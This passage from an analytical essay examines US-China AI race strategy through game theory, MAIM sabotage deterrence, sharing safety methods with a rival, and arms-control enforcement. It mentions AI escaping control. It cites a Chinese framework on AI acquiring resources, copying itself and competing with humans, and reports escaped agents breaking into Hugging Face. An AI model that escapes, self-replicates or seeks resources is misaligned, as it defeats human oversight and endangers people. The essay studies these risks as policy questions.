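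Fighting never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centers, deprived the players of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to rush deployment. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Games went better when players paused before they reached the most advanced systems, as one would expect from Tan's model.

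The games can show how a crisis might unfold, but not how often one would. The facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well educated, and from Europe or North America, and many already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. The designers deliberately made AI progress fast, although they later found their timetable more accurate than they had expected. Players also didn't face the real consequences of decisions such as bombing a data center.

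### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a system of deterrence based on the third move, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and in extreme cases by attacking its data centers. They think the major powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

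Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a state two reasons to sabotage its rival. The rival may lose control of its AI, or it may keep control and dominate everyone else. The harm of yielding to a racer divides neatly into these two parts:

N − S = (1 − q1)(N − L) + q1(N − D).

The first term is the expected harm from the rival's victory, and the second is the expected harm from its failure. For the cautious state, they are 1.4 and 28.8 when q1 is 30 percent, and 2 and 0 when q1 is zero.

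These motives can conflict. If the racer makes its system safer, a state that fears an accident has less to worry about, but a state that fears domination has more, because the project is now more likely to succeed. Inspections of the racer's safety measures might satisfy the first state, but the second would want a guarantee of its independence, as in the simulation games. A sabotage threat is therefore weak evidence about q1, since a state might sabotage a perfectly safe project to avoid defeat.

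*Superintelligence Strategy* takes the danger of an accident seriously. Its main example is an "intelligence recursion", a fully automated version of the AI research feedback loop. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people run such a process at full speed with today's safeguards. On that view, a single such project has a high q1.

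The most obvious objection to MAIM is that it could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a well-funded state project might use its own AI to find and fix security flaws until hackers could no longer do much damage. Its rivals could then stop it only with missiles. They might fire at the wrong building, or at a racer that had not understood the threat. Deterrence works only if leaders on both sides believe that the other side considers the project intolerable, and some leaders may not receive that message.

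Katzke and Futerman add that a limited attack with conventional or cyber weapons may be more tempting than a nuclear one because it seems less likely to bring full retaliation. A rival that can steal the leader's work can keep up and has less need to attack, so good security may make an attack more likely.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that missiles are the last resort, and that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept both points and can't say whether MAIM or an unrestrained race is riskier. They are more skeptical that states could carefully calibrate deterrence, because nobody knows the right level.

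The other objection is that sabotage wouldn't stop AI progress for long. Data centers are large and easy to find, but better algorithms and chips can come from anywhere, and developers may learn to spread a training run over many sites. Even in wars involving the leading cyber powers, very few cyberattacks have had a large effect. The best reply is that a delay is still worth having if people use the time to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might provide such a delay, though they worry that states would meanwhile train their AI systems to fight each other, which would encourage the systems to seek power.

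Threats can also make a racer more careless. Suppose a project has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody interferes, and sabotage stops it 60 percent of the time. Leaving aside the risk of war, sabotage cuts the risk of catastrophe to 12 percent. But suppose fear of sabotage makes the racer hide its work and hurry, so that a project that survives has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 20 percent. If sabotage works only 30 percent of the time, the overall risk is 35 percent, and the restrained state would have been safer doing nothing.

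A state has to act before the system spreads, while the evidence of danger is still weak. That seems a good reason to prefer quiet and reversible actions.

### Helping the racer

A state that can't stop its rival might try to make the rival's project safer. It could share methods for testing and containing AI systems, or report its own accidents so that the rival doesn't repeat them. Even in an arms race, the restrained state has an interest in giving this help, because a catastrophe caused by the rival's AI could harm both states.

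If the racer keeps the same speed whatever happens, each percentage point by which help lowers q1 raises the restrained state's payoff, S, by one hundredth of L − D. Cutting q1 from 30 to 20 percent raises S by 0.4 for the state in the main examples and by 9.4 for the cautious one. A state that considers defeat as bad as extinction gains nothing, because its L and D are equal.

Help can backfire if the rival hasn't yet decided to race. In the winner-only pattern with both risks at 50 percent, T is 5 and R is 6, so each state is willing to hold back if the other does. If one then gives the other a safety method and both use it, lowering the risk to 30 percent, T rises to 7. Because T now exceeds R, racing alone becomes tempting, and the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. If both then race, each gets 3.5 instead of 6, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 30 percent.

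The racer may also use the help to go faster. Under Tan's formula, halving the time spent on safety research changes the risk to its square root. Suppose a shared method halves the risk at any given pace, so a 25 percent risk drops to 12.5 percent. If the racer then spends half as long on safety, the risk returns to 25 percent. A project that started at 4 percent would end at 10 percent.

A restrained state should be selective about what it shares. Warnings about specific failures, and tools for detecting or shutting down an escaped system, do relatively little to speed up a project. A method that makes an AI follow orders more reliably lowers the risk of an accident, but it also makes the AI more useful to an army. The state could attach conditions to its help, such as inspections or a slower pace.

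The best real example involves a company rather than a government. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the company analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. A Chinese tool thus helped to deal with an accident that began in the United States. The usual argument against such openness is that it lets people modify and redistribute models with little oversight.

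The simulation games offer some evidence about who pays for safety. Companies close to finishing either ignored it until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect some free riding in reality too, but still think it worthwhile for someone to fund shared safety research. They also found that sharing can't wait until the last moment, because a racer may need time and skill to adapt a safety method to a system it wasn't made for.

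### Assurance and enforcement

Mutual restraint is better for both states than any of this, if they can arrange it. The arrangement they need depends on the game. In the stag hunt with both risks at 50 percent, a state that secretly breaks an agreement gets 5 instead of 6, so it has no reason to cheat and only needs confidence that its rival isn't cheating. Inspections can provide that confidence without changing either state's payoffs.

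In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is holding back isn't enough to keep a state from racing. With both risks at 30 percent, a state that cheats while its rival holds back gets 7 points instead of 6. The states also need enforcement through a penalty that makes cheating unattractive. If inspectors catch half of all cheaters, the penalty has to be more than 2 points.

Early detection can enforce restraint, because a state that catches its rival in time can start racing too. The cheater then gets 3.5 instead of 7. In this example, a 29 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating worse on average than restraint. The threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a racer in a prisoner's dilemma.

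In Chicken, a threat to respond to cheating by racing isn't believable. A state that discovers cheating does best to yield because a second racer would add so much danger, and the cheater knows this. An agreement in that situation therefore needs some other penalty, such as sanctions or sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about assurance. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating often also reveal military secrets. Inspections work best when inspectors can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use and when the technology isn't already widely used in the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They concede that this may change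 if developers learn to use smaller or scattered ones. In their view, an arms control agreement on superintelligence would need little enforcement, because rational states would not want to break it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is much more skeptical. Armies want exactly the dangerous abilities that a pause would forbid, so each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. This is slightly at odds with their view that a full-speed recursion would probably escape control, since a cheater would be risking its own survival. They answer that frightened officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat.

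The disagreement is partly about q1. A high enough risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so an agreement needs less enforcement when leaders believe a lone project is more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sensibly want both assurance and enforcement, since nobody can be sure how tempting cheating will look. But they note that, beyond severe economic sanctions, there are few concrete proposals for strong enough penalties.

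The simulation games somewhat support the skeptics. Defections were common in the few games that included an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The rules may have encouraged this, since the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wished to comply or defect. Cheating was harder when the players put more work into verification.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

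Chinese official documents treat loss of control as a real possibility. The Straits Times reports that a 2024 safety framework, issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to these possibilities. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". These warnings concern AI in general and don't single out American projects.

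In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. This is a complaint that a rival's AI endangers China, but the damage would not require a loss of control, because hackers who control such a model could do it too. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) lists the security of China's political regime among the minister's concerns, a worry closer to the fear of domination than to the fear of an accident.

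The warnings also did not lead Beijing to welcome restraint on American terms. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected when the head of Anthropic urged the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. To demand that only one side slow down is to ask that side to accept S.

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's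 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Such a rule might prevent a machine from starting a war, but it wouldn't contain a system that escaped from a laboratory.

The most relevant step came at their Washington summit in September, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The agreement did not require either government to say that the other losing control of an AI system would endanger its own country. But the channel could matter a great deal if an escaped American system turned up in a Chinese power company's network, because it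 would look very much like an attack.
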